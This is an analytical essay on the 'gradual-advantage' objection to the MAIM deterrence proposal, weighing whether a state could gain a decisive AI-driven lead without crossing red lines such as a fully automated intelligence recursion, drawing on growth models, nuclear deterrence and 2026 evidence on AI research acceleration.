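# The gradual-advantage objection to Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM)

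## What MAIM proposes and where the objection strikes

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a proposal for keeping rival states from using artificial intelligence to dominate one another. Under MAIM, a state would hold back from a bid for dominance through AI because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. The gradual-advantage objection is that a state could instead build a decisive economic and military lead in small steps, using AI that falls short of superintelligence, without any one step provoking sabotage.

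Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) introduced MAIM in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. They write about rival states in general, but much of the debate since has treated the United States as the leader in AI and China as the state that might resort to sabotage. MAIM is the deterrence part of a wider strategy. The other parts are nonproliferation, which would keep dangerous AI out of terrorists' hands, and competitiveness, which covers chip manufacturing, military adoption of AI and the economic shifts that automation may bring.

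### Why rivals would sabotage a superintelligence project

Hendrycks and colleagues define superintelligence as "AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". The Center for AI Safety, in *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, presents the case for deterrence as a dilemma. A state that builds such a system and keeps control of it could undermine its rivals' security. If the state loses control, every state is in danger, including the builder. Rivals therefore have reason to stop the project either way.

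Promises of good behavior would do little to change this. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to MAIM's critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that American promises to use a superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia, for example.

Rivals also have the means to sabotage AI projects. Hendrycks and Khoja observe that frontier AI development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centers so large and hot that they are hard to put underground. Security at most AI companies is lax, and the supply chains for the best chips are fragile. To fix these weaknesses, a state would have to spend a great deal of time and money that could otherwise go to the race itself. A government that foresees sabotage therefore has less reason to start, and the threat can work without anyone carrying it out.

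The name plays on mutual assured destruction (MAD), the condition in which nuclear powers refrain from attacking because each could still destroy the other after a first strike. Hendrycks and Khoja treat the parallel as a teaching aid and point to a large difference. MAD rests on retaliation for an attack, whereas MAIM rests on preemption, in which a state disrupts a project before it can do harm. They compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. An AI project may offer no event as clear as a missile launch, so rivals have to decide, while the work is still going on, that it has become too dangerous to tolerate. The gradual-advantage objection concerns that decision.

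Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible responses on an escalation ladder, from mild to severe. Espionage is at the bottom, followed by covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, and physical strikes on data centers, which they think some leaders might contemplate but would probably not need. At the top are wider hostilities that threaten assets unrelated to AI. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, gives two reasons for climbing slowly. The target gets chances to back down, and the attacker, who cannot be sure that milder measures will work, learns whether harsher ones are necessary.

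### What would set off the sabotage

"Superintelligence Strategy," the paper that proposes MAIM, treats intelligence recursion as the most concerning activity. This is fully autonomous AI research and development, in which many AIs design the next generation without human researchers. In the paper's example, one AI does world-class AI research at 100 times human pace, and its owner makes 10,000 copies. Together the copies supply the raw labor of a million researchers, and they never sleep. Even if all this labor sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI progress would fit into a single year.

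A short lead could matter so much because the recursion would widen it. If a rival starts the year six months behind and makes one year's worth of progress at the old pace while the leader makes ten, the rival ends the year nine and a half years behind. Without the recursion, it would still be six months behind.

Hendrycks and colleagues have two terms for what a state might do with such a lead. Subnuclear dominance is the power to subdue rivals in every contest short of nuclear war, without disrupting nuclear deterrence. A strategic monopoly upends the nuclear balance and leaves rivals at one state's mercy. Critics more often speak of a decisive strategic advantage, which the policy analysts Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, describe as a position in which even nuclear-armed adversaries could offer no significant resistance. In *On the Rationality of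 Deterring ASI* (2025), his launch post for the paper, Hendrycks concedes that undermining MAD is "a high bar". A state that gained its lead gradually might reach subnuclear dominance long before it could undermine MAD, if it ever could.

*Superintelligence Strategy* is less definite about where sabotage would begin. A month after its publication, MIRI complained that it had not precisely defined its red line, the threshold that should trigger a response. In the abstract, the trigger is an "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance"; elsewhere it is "destabilizing AI projects" or a bid for a strategic monopoly. In his launch post, Hendrycks predicts that rivals will act against anyone "transparently aiming for a decisive strategic advantage", and adds that powerful states will not accept "a large disadvantage in AI capabilities". The three authors' TIME op-ed, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of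 Superintelligent AI*, refers to a nation "on the cusp of wielding superintelligent AI". Hendrycks and Khoja later settled on projects that rivals perceive as "imminent threats to their survival".

A rival would have to watch for different things depending on whether the trigger is a bid for dominance, an intelligence recursion, or a large disadvantage. A bid depends on intent, and a government building data centers for economic growth may have no intention of dominating anyone, or may be hiding it. A recursion is an activity. Hendrycks, in a post that MIRI quotes, gave "a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research" as an example of a red line, but a state could avoid that activity and still pull ahead. A large disadvantage is a condition that a state can fall into however its rival got ahead.

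A defender of MAIM, in a comment below Wildeford and Delaney's article, argues for this last standard. The commenter holds that a state is endangered by the capability gap between it and its rival, not by the level either has reached. Even stealing a rival's model would then count as a kind of maiming attack, because it narrows the gap. This reading of MAIM is the most favorable to its defenders, since it covers a gradual lead in principle. But it leaves them with a measurement problem, because when a gap widens a little every few months, no particular size marks the point at which to act. The same commenter thinks a recursion differs from other kinds of AI development because it could turn a small gap in time into a large gap in capability.

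Hendrycks was more specific about capabilities in *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI*, a podcast by Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja (2025). He said AI with expert-level virology would worry superpowers mainly because terrorists might obtain it, which gives them a reason to cooperate rather than sabotage each other. AI that could find nuclear submarines underwater would be more destabilizing, because it would threaten a state's ability to strike back. An AI could presumably do that without being vastly better than humans at nearly everything, so in at least one of Hendrycks's own examples, the danger comes before superintelligence.

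### Prediction and recommendation

MAIM is both a forecast and a recommendation, and readers have had trouble telling the two apart. Delaney's review of the debate, *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, distinguishes "descriptive MAIM", the claim that threats or acts of sabotage will prevent any one state from developing superintelligence alone, from "normative MAIM", the claim that states should work to bring about and stabilize such a standoff. Hendrycks and colleagues defend both. They argue that MAIM is already the default, and they recommend making it safer through measures such as clearly communicated escalation ladders, data centers far from cities, and greater transparency. They deny that they are advocating attacks.

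Wildeford and Delaney criticized the MAIM paper for blurring a descriptive claim with a normative one. In a comment on the launch post, a forum curator who otherwise admired the paper complained that it kept presenting what its authors wanted to happen as inevitable. A commenter who defended MAIM under Wildeford and Delaney's article granted that the paper "could have been clearer" about the distinction. According to this commenter, the descriptive claim is that large AI projects are exposed to sabotage and that rivals have reason to exploit this. The normative claim is that states should preserve that exposure even as technology makes it easier to hide or harden a project.

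Delaney puts the chance that the descriptive claim comes true at about 25 percent, by multiplying three estimates: a 70 percent chance that China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence, a 60 percent chance that China will then delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down. These estimates all concern a response to unilateral superintelligence, so the calculation could leave out a state that gains its advantage without building superintelligence. Delaney does note, however, that superintelligence has no discrete threshold and that the gap in capabilities is what matters.

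If a state can gain a decisive lead without provoking sabotage, the prediction fails for that route, even if states that attempt a recursion are sabotaged. The objection also counts against the recommendation. A government that followed the recommendation would avoid hardening its own AI projects in ways that rivals might see as a drastic escalation, and would rely on the threat of sabotage to restrain those rivals. If a rival then got ahead by slower means, the government would have given up some protection and relied on a threat that never applied to those means.

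Hendrycks and Khoja want states to tie their threats to especially risky methods, such as a recursion, so that even a rival bent on racing would choose less risky ones. This may well improve safety, but it also gives rivals an incentive to shift the balance of power gradually. States can still amend a recommendation, for instance by agreeing on earlier red lines, so MAIM could remain sound advice even if this flaw makes it wrong as a forecast.

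### The objection as an argument

The objection has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI short of superintelligence can give one state a decisive advantage by degrees.
2. No step on the way crosses a red line that a rival could state and monitor.
3. A rival will not find any one step worth the cost of sabotage.

So the advantage can become decisive before MAIM comes into play.

The first premise is about what AI can do for a state's economy and armed forces. It is compatible with everything Hendrycks and colleagues say about superintelligence, since superintelligence could still lead to dominance even if these economic and military gains can too.

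The second premise sets a test for red lines. MIRI lists three conditions for a workable one: nobody can take the unwanted action without crossing it, and the deterring state can both monitor it and communicate it clearly. A line around fully automated research might be easy to communicate. But if a state can become dominant without fully automating its research, the line fails the first condition, no matter how well rivals can monitor it.

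A rival does not strictly need a line, however. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence can work through ambiguity, and a government that had announced nothing could still decide at some point to sabotage a project. The argument therefore needs its third premise, which is also the easiest to misread. Even if no single step justifies sabotage, the accumulated steps might, and a government can respond to the total. For the conclusion to hold, the premise must make the stronger claim that, at every point until its position is lost, the rival judges waiting a little longer to be better than acting now. Whether governments behave like this depends on what they fear and what they stand to lose, and cannot be deduced from the small size of each step.

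Critics have made a weaker and a stronger version of the objection, and a defender of MAIM has to show different things to answer each. In the weaker version, AI development still leads to superintelligence, but no clear threshold marks the approach to it. Wildeford and Delaney call this the "salami slicing problem", after the tactic of taking something in slices too small to provoke a fight. MIRI and Delaney also raise it, and Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the research organization RAND, likewise sees no obvious threshold at which to attack. Supporters of MAIM can answer this version by proposing better or earlier thresholds.

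In the stronger version, a state becomes dominant without superintelligence. Better detection of superintelligence projects would not help, because there would be none to detect. A rival that wanted to prevent that dominance would have to threaten ordinary data centers, factories and weapons programs, and MAIM does not propose to stop that kind of competition. In the podcast with Frazier and colleagues, Hendrycks spoke of channeling rivalry away from superintelligence and into robotics, AI chips and drones. Those are fields in which a gradual lead would build up.

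The stronger version is harder to defend because gradual progress also helps the state that is behind. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that any country will open up a large lead if capabilities advance without a sudden jump, and in 2025 they put China only about six months behind the United States. Delaney describes a trade-off in which China may be caught unawares if AI progress is too fast, but the United States may never gain a decisive advantage if progress is too slow. Defenders of the first premise have to explain how a lead can grow until it is decisive while a capable rival has time to copy, steal or catch up.

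## Could AI short of superintelligence give one state a decisive advantage?

Much of the case for the first premise comes from Hendrycks and colleagues themselves. They expect that a country's stock of AI chips may come to define its power. AI agents can do the work of skilled employees, so a country that buys chips is in effect buying labor. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, agrees that once AI can do most jobs, how much AI a country can run will matter to its economy much as labor does today, "even if there is no full strategic dominance". For that to happen, AI agents have to be good enough to employ in large numbers, but they don't have to be superintelligent.

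The MAIM paper also says that weapons which leave nuclear deterrence intact could still confer "sweeping advantages". It allows that an intelligence recursion might not be explosive, but says it could outpace rivals anyway. A state that gained a lead this way would gain it gradually, but would still have crossed the paper's clearest red line.

Even so, few people state the stronger version of the objection. Most writers on decisive advantage from AI have superintelligence in mind. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), a survey of such views, quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner's claim that a lead of mere months could be decisive, but he makes this conditional on a rapid intelligence explosion. MAIM's critics tend to assume the same. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold describes a country becoming an "economic behemoth",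 but only after it has built superintelligence.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) comes closest to the stronger version. Davidson suggests that the leading AI country might gain a decisive advantage through economic growth alone, "without acting aggressively towards other countries and without breaking any international norms". He calls the argument speculative and sets aside whether other countries would intervene by force.

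Two countries that grow at the same percentage rate keep the same relative size. Davidson argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that automates both mental and physical work, could make larger economies grow faster. A country could then turn output into more labor, and that labor into more output. He models this as Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time and k is a constant. In this model, the growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so an economy twice as large has twice the growth rate.

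Suppose the leader starts twice as large as its rival and initially grows at 10 percent a year, while the rival grows at 5 percent. Under this equation, the leader is three times as large as the rival after five years and eleven times as large after nine. In year ten the leader's output becomes infinite, so the equation can only describe a limited period. Most of the divergence comes late, when the leader's economy is growing far faster than any country's ever has.

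Trade makes it harder for one state to outgrow the rest of the world. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and if it tried to do this alone, other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or trading bloc would need to start with more than half of world output. He thinks a lead in AI could plausibly raise the United States to that level, and notes that the United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

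Davidson takes the spread of technology more seriously as an objection. Copying a technology is easier than inventing it, which helped Japan and China grow faster than the United States during the twentieth century. A rival can hack the leader's companies, train its own models on the answers of a model it has paid to use, or buy a robot and take it apart. American AI companies would also have strong reasons to sell their services to factories abroad, and much of the new machinery might therefore end up outside the United States. He tentatively concludes that the leader could outgrow the rest of the world only through a concerted effort to stop technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely form of this effort is an American-led bloc extending today's export controls on AI chips.

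A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Davidson's post thinks he overrates this obstacle, because once AIs do all the research, no human employees will know the secrets, so nobody can leak them. The commenter adds that even a small nation could outgrow the rest of the world if it had a head start of years, or perhaps months, in an intelligence explosion and nobody attacked or embargoed it. But this version of the growth argument depends on the kind of recursion that MAIM is supposed to deter. If the leading state avoids recursion, people will still do much of the research, and secrets will still leak.

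### How quickly a growth gap adds up

Without such an explosion, a lead grows much more slowly. If two economies start out equal and grow at yearly rates g and h, the ratio between them after t years is ((1 + g) / (1 + h)) raised to the power t. The table applies this formula to a rival growing at 4 percent a year. Its last column shows how long the leader would need to become 15 times as large as the rival, roughly the ratio between the American and Russian economies.

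| Leader's growth | Ratio after 10 years | Ratio after 20 years | Years until the ratio is 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 1.46 | 2.13 | 72 |
| 15% | 2.73 | 7.47 | 27 |

These figures support the objection in one respect. The ratio rises by the same proportion every year, about 4 percent in the slower case and 11 percent in the faster one, so no year stands out as the time to act.

Projections of AI-driven growth also give reasons to doubt that one state would gain a decisive advantage. Growth of 15 percent a year would make an economy four times as large within a decade, and nobody could hide the power plants and factories behind it. The rival would also have years to adopt the same technology. If it reached 15 percent growth itself after five years, the ratio of the leader's economy to its own would stop rising at about 1.65. The leader would keep an advantage, but hardly one that would leave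 a major power helpless.

But economic size is only a rough guide to military strength. AI might improve an army in ways that do not appear in growth figures. In a RAND report, Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026) identify four military competitions that AI could reshape: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralized against decentralized command, and cyber offense against cyber defense. A state could make progress in any of these with systems narrower than a superintelligence.

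Some of that progress would be hard to see. In a November 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace says that if a country threatens a rival's nuclear forces by filling the ocean with sensors or building a vast missile defense, others will notice and have time to respond. But they may never know if it uses AI to get more out of the satellite images and intercepted signals it already collects. This supports the first premise better than economic growth does, because a rival cannot adapt to an advantage it has not noticed.

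### Nuclear weapons as a limit on dominance

Winter-Levy also draws a comparison with Russia. The United States has a far larger economy and stronger conventional forces, but it has limited leverage over Russia on the matters Russia cares about most. He told Rodriguez that disputes between nuclear powers depend less on which side is stronger than on which will accept the higher risk of nuclear war. A state that fears for its territory or the survival of its government will accept a very high risk.

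To escape this limit, a leader would have to remove its rival's second-strike capability, the ability to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating one. Winter-Levy's colleague Nikita Lalwani described three ways to do this: destroy all the rival's nuclear weapons at once, cut the networks that carry its launch orders, or build missile defenses good enough to stop whatever weapons were left.

All three are difficult. A single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing even one would probably rule out any meaningful victory for the attacker. Seawater blocks radar, and a defender can play recordings of a submarine through underwater speakers as a decoy. On land, the defender can drape netting over roads or build dummy missile launchers. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think a cyberattack on the command networks may be the most plausible route, though Delaney notes that states can cut those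 networks off from outside connections. No one can rehearse such an attack on the real target, so a leader would have to risk their own country's cities on an untested system.

Slow progress makes a decisive advantage even harder to gain. Winter-Levy argues that the danger depends on whether AI produces a military advantage faster than other states can adapt, and many of the ways to adapt are cheap and simple. If a state takes twenty years to gain its lead, its rivals have that long to build more launchers and better decoys. The main exception is hidden advances in intelligence analysis, but a cautious rival could guard against these without knowing exactly what they were.

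The strength of this reply depends on what "decisive" means. If it means overpowering even a nuclear-armed rival, a gradual route looks unlikely to succeed. But a state with much better drones and cyberweapons and a much larger economy might still get its way on trade or in regional disputes, where its rival would not risk nuclear war. Even that is uncertain, since, as Winter-Levy points out, the United States lost in Vietnam and against the Taliban despite an unquestioned technological lead.

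### What MAIM's defenders reply

The commenter under Wildeford and Delaney's article argues that the danger to a state comes from the capability gap. If so, a small and steady lead is not a great threat. The commenter adds that both sides would have less reason to sabotage each other if they were highly confident that the gap would stay small throughout AI's development. It would then matter little if MAIM did not deter such a lead.

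But the gap in power between two states can grow even if the gap in AI capability stays small. The two economies in the table could be using identical AI models, and one might still grow faster because it had more chips, cheaper electricity, or companies that reorganized around the technology more quickly. The capability-gap reply hardly applies to a lead of this kind, which comes from the quantity and use of AI rather than its quality.

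Hendrycks and Khoja argue instead that a recursion is "the most plausible path to AI dominance", even for a country only months ahead. They contrast sole access to superintelligence with traditional military asymmetries, which they call "costly but bearable". If that is right, a deterrence regime should concentrate on recursion, as MAIM does. But the most plausible path need not be the only one. A state deterred from attempting a recursion would have more reason to try the next best path, and many individually bearable disadvantages might become unbearable as they accumulate.

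The MAIM paper responds more directly. Its table of threats and remedies lists the "shifting basis of power" under competitiveness and assigns only superweapons and the loss of control over a recursion to MAIM. So Hendrycks and colleagues foresaw that AI would redistribute power by ordinary means, and they did not expect sabotage to prevent it. They recommend that a state worried about falling behind make its own chips and bring AI into its armed forces.

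This is a concession that MAIM does not cover the gradual route, at least until that route leads to a superweapon. It also answers the objection only for states that can keep up, since advice to compete does not help a state that competes and loses. The division is also hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that superpowers will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities, since a country could fall into one just by losing the competition for chips.

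### The gap between the United States and China in 2026

Delaney argues that if AI improves slowly, the United States may never gain a decisive advantage, because China could follow close behind, especially if it can still steal American models late in the process. China would then have no large gap to fear and no need for sabotage. Mazarr goes further and argues that gradual progress is stabilizing. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, unevenly across fields, so that no single moment lets one country impose its will. This is a good reason to doubt a sudden takeover, but it does not rule out a lead that builds up over those steps. Mazarr himself wants the United States to keep investing so that it does not fall "decisively behind".

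Evidence from 2026 mostly supports Delaney on model quality. According to Bloomberg Intelligence figures in ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), Chinese models trailed American ones in performance by 6 percent in June, down from 9 percent in May and an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. By October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at about 3 percent, though China Daily is a state newspaper. American restrictions on the best chips and the machines that make them have so far not stopped Chinese models from catching up, even though Davidson considers such controls the most likely way for one bloc to pull ahead.

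Chan and Castillo (2026), in *As the world debates the risks of AI*, likewise reported in September that China appeared to be erasing the American lead. They quote Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University, who calls the gap "narrow and fragile". In late November, however, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind. He cites export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of another.

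A 3 percent gap in test scores and a nine-month gap can both be accurate because they measure different things. Scores bunch together as models approach the top of a test, so a small difference in scores can reflect a larger one in ability. A gap in months matters more the faster the field is moving. If progress doubles in speed, a country that stays nine months behind is twice as far behind in capability. Still, Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind in 2025, and nine months is the pessimistic end of the range at the end of 2026. Neither country has the kind of lead in models that the objection requires.

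China's position also does not depend on one company. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading American developers and dozens of strong Chinese ones. Losing any one of the Chinese developers would therefore do little to stop China from following.

Computing power may be a greater source of advantage. Delaney warns that even with the same models as the United States, China might be unable to compete because it has fewer chips to run them on. If AI labor becomes as important as Hendrycks and colleagues expect, a country with three times the chips could have roughly three times the AI workforce, however good its rival's models are. But according to Mazarr, Chinese experts mostly see a gradual contest in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. They also expect open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt,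 to win China long-term influence over the world's AI networks despite being less powerful. A RAND paper adds that a country that loses the race to advanced AI could still pull ahead later if it is better at withstanding the accidents and disruption that AI causes. A gradual advantage could therefore go to the country with the weaker models, and sabotaging a leading AI project would not prevent that.

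## Is there a clear red line before superintelligence?

The objection's second premise is that a state could gain a large lead without superintelligence and without taking any step that rivals could name and detect. If there were such a step, MAIM might still stop the state from gaining that lead.

Wildeford and Delaney find no red line in AI equivalent to those for nuclear weapons. If the United States moves toward superintelligence gradually, they ask, "where does China draw a red line?" A state can live with a rival's nuclear weapons for decades and still know when to respond because, they observe, a launch is unmistakable. For countries outside the five that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes as nuclear powers, the line is building the weapons, and Wildeford and Delaney consider that line clear too.

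### Why AI development may have no threshold

MIRI expects AI's help to AI researchers to increase smoothly. A state could therefore approach an intelligence recursion in small steps, and a rival would struggle to show at any step that the state had crossed the line. MIRI also thinks very little may separate an acceptable use of AI, such as writing software autonomously, from a cyberweapon that could disable a nuclear arsenal. If so, a rival that waits for clear proof of danger may get it too late to act.

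One remedy would be to draw the line earlier, at the capabilities that let AIs work as researchers rather than at their use as researchers, but MIRI doubts that this would work. Training a model to program well will probably also make it better at AI research, even unintentionally, so the line would have to cover most leading models. Developers cannot reliably predict how good their next model will be at a given task, such as finding security flaws. They can also make a model much more capable after its initial training, so a model that is below the line when inspectors test it may later cross it.

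Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, questions whether the line should be drawn at development. Drawing it there assumes that a state either has or has not developed the dangerous capability, and that a state which develops it will succeed in building it into its armed forces. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of the tank, which Britain introduced in the First World War but Germany used more systematically in the Second. If the advantage comes from adoption, it grows gradually across army units and procurement contracts, and a line around research does not cover it. Lonergan thinks states have a better chance of deterring particular uses of military AI than its development, but a gradual lead may never involve a use that stands out.

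A rival would also need a way to measure progress, but Arnold argues in AI Frontiers that what it can most easily count (computing power, chips and data centers) is a poor guide. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with R1, a model it had built with much less infrastructure than American developers used, partly through better algorithms. Counting chips can also cause false alarms. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud-computing service, another government might wrongly conclude that China was surging ahead in AI.

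### A line at fully autonomous research

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM already has a usable line in the intelligence recursion, and that disrupting one would clearly be warranted.

The basis for this reply is in the MAIM paper's appendix of frequently asked questions, where Hendrycks and colleagues reject artificial general intelligence as a threshold because AI's abilities are uneven. A system might automate much of the economy and still be unable to fold clothes. They want policy to depend on three specific capabilities instead: highly sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology, and fully autonomous AI research and development. This makes the line more concrete, but the appendix doesn't directly answer the objection that a state could approach each capability gradually. For an intelligence recursion, they propose measuring the share of computing power that developers spend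 on improving safeguards and the risk of human extinction that developers are willing to run. A rival could not use either metric to determine how much of the research AI was doing.

A line at full autonomy is easy to communicate but much harder to monitor. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand inspections. MIRI considers this circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to punish a violation it could detect only through the inspections it is demanding. To avoid this circularity, the state would have to threaten something else, such as assets unrelated to dangerous AI.

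A state could also get most of the benefit of a recursion while staying below the line. Suppose AIs propose, run and interpret every experiment, and a handful of employees approve the results. The research would not be fully autonomous, but it might be nearly as fast. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn, in a passage on military command, that human oversight can shrink to a reflexive click of "accept, accept, accept". In May, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, raised a similar concern about the AI company Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR agreed with the conclusion but objected that the argument did not account for how much AI could accelerate research before automating it fully.

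### Too fast to catch or too gradual to notice?

MIRI warns that a recursion might move too quickly for a rival to respond, and also that progress toward one is too smooth for a rival to tell when anyone has crossed the line. These complaints seem to conflict, since slow progress should leave time to act and sudden progress should produce an event to act on. In reply to the worry about speed, Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put the time from the start of a recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which would leave plenty of time for sabotage.

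Both complaints can be true if they apply to different stages. Suppose AI does a share f of research work at s times human speed, while people do the rest at their old pace. Overall, research then runs 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s) times as fast as before. The table uses s = 100, the figure in the MAIM paper's example.

| Share of research work done by AI | Speed of research compared with before |
|---|---|
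| 26% | 1.3 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 9 times |
| 99% | 50 times |
| 100% | 100 times |

AI's share of the work could rise steadily by a few points every month, but the work would hardly speed up until late because people would still be slowing the rest of it. Most of the acceleration comes after AI has taken over 90 percent, so precise measurement matters most near the end. If an intelligence service estimated the share at 94 percent, give or take five points, the acceleration could be anywhere from eightfold to fiftyfold.

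The formula leaves out the chips that researchers need for experiments. A shortage of them would lower the highest figures and make the last stretch less abrupt. Even so, the months or years that Hendrycks and Khoja count on help a rival only if it recognizes when they have begun.

### Automated AI research in 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). People still supervised the work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

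By the formula above, a share of 26 percent would make research only about a third faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier pace. This estimate is higher, perhaps because AI also speeds up work that people lead. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent eleven weeks on the assessment, reviewing internal data on released and unreleased models and interviewing about fifteen employees. The team tentatively attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. Its estimates of the new pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one, depending on how it analyzed the benchmarks, and the estimate fell to 1.4 times when it included other companies' models.

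METR said that much of the unpublished evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's researchers were also unsure how to put it together. METR was invited to inspect the evidence, and a rival's spies would probably have seen less, although they would not have had to respect the company's redactions, which covered most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that the capabilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure, even in public models.

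A rival that watched only released products might have missed the acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) grants that the public models alone are consistent with one jump and an otherwise unchanged pace. The acceleration becomes clear only when one includes models that Anthropic had kept for internal use. Mowshowitz quotes Wildeford making the same point.

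Anthropic also has a threshold, which proved hard to apply. The company meets it if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). In a public report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly but had not yet doubled the pace. In a confidential version of the report, the company was less certain and thought it plausible that the pace had more than doubled (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR thought it plausible that models from July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

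In early November, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded that Anthropic already had. Anthropic had chosen the number and had all of its own data, yet about three months after its August report it was still unclear whether the company had met the threshold. A foreign government would find this harder to determine, especially with a threshold that a company can meet by changing its expectations.

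Full autonomy might be easier to recognize than a doubling in the pace of progress. A company whose AIs did all the research would look very different from its competitors, whereas one progressing at 2.1 times the old pace would look much like one progressing at 1.9 times. AI also seems to have been some way short of full autonomy in 2026. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and projected that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and that nearly full automation was plausible by the end of that year.

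Under MAIM, a leader can gain a large advantage before anyone reaches the red line. At twice the old pace, a leader makes two years' worth of progress in one. A rival that starts six months behind and does not speed up ends the year eighteen months behind, even though nobody has attempted a recursion. In practice, rivals also use AI in their research, and the estimates of China's lag at the end of 2026 are well below eighteen months. But the red line does not protect a rival from falling behind in this way.

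Cotra also thinks that a doubling understates how far automation has gone. A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. If AI speeds up only the algorithms, they have to improve more than twice as fast for the overall rate of progress to double, and she estimates two to three times as fast. Improving algorithms takes computing power for experiments as well as researchers' labor. If the two matter equally, labor has to increase by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Further improvements also get harder to find, so she suggests that AI may now be multiplying researchers' labor by about ten. She stresses that this is very uncertain, but if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

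Depending on the measure, the same company in the same few months was a quarter of the way to automated research, progressing at double speed, or getting ten times as much out of its researchers. States that wanted a red line short of full autonomy would first have to agree on which measure to use.

### Deterrence without a precise line

Hendrycks and Khoja also reply that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have indicated that the United States would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on its critical infrastructure with nuclear force. The exact threshold is unclear, but no rival has tested it by taking down the American power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja also point to law, where terms as loose as "reasonable" still constrain behavior. They agree that a threshold can be too vague, and give "AGI" as an example.

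Ambiguity does help against salami slicing. If a state announces an exact line, its rival knows that every step short of it is safe, whereas with an uncertain line every step carries some risk, and a cautious government may stop well before it has to. But the victim cannot miss a blackout, so in the power-grid case the uncertainty is mostly about the response. With AI, the deterring state may not know what its rival has done. Taiwan, which MIRI uses to illustrate deterrence, is more like the power grid, because the United States is deliberately vague about whether it would fight but everyone would notice an invasion. Courts usually decide what was reasonable after the event, and a state that fears a decisive lead cannot wait that long.

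Lonergan's account of cyber deterrence supports the same conclusion. Great powers have had some success in deterring specific cyberattacks, but they have struggled to deter one another from developing and using malicious cyber tools in general. Deterring a gradual lead in AI is more like the second task.

Hendrycks and Khoja expect continuing talks to make an ambiguous line clearer. A defender of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's article, suggests official and unofficial meetings at which states would explain which projects worry them most. Such talks could at least establish what counts as a recursion, though they may not do so quickly. Lonergan notes that the United States and China have struggled to agree on what human control of AI-enabled weapons means, and "fully autonomous" research raises much the same question. The threat would also have to influence private companies,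 whose interests may differ from those of their governments.

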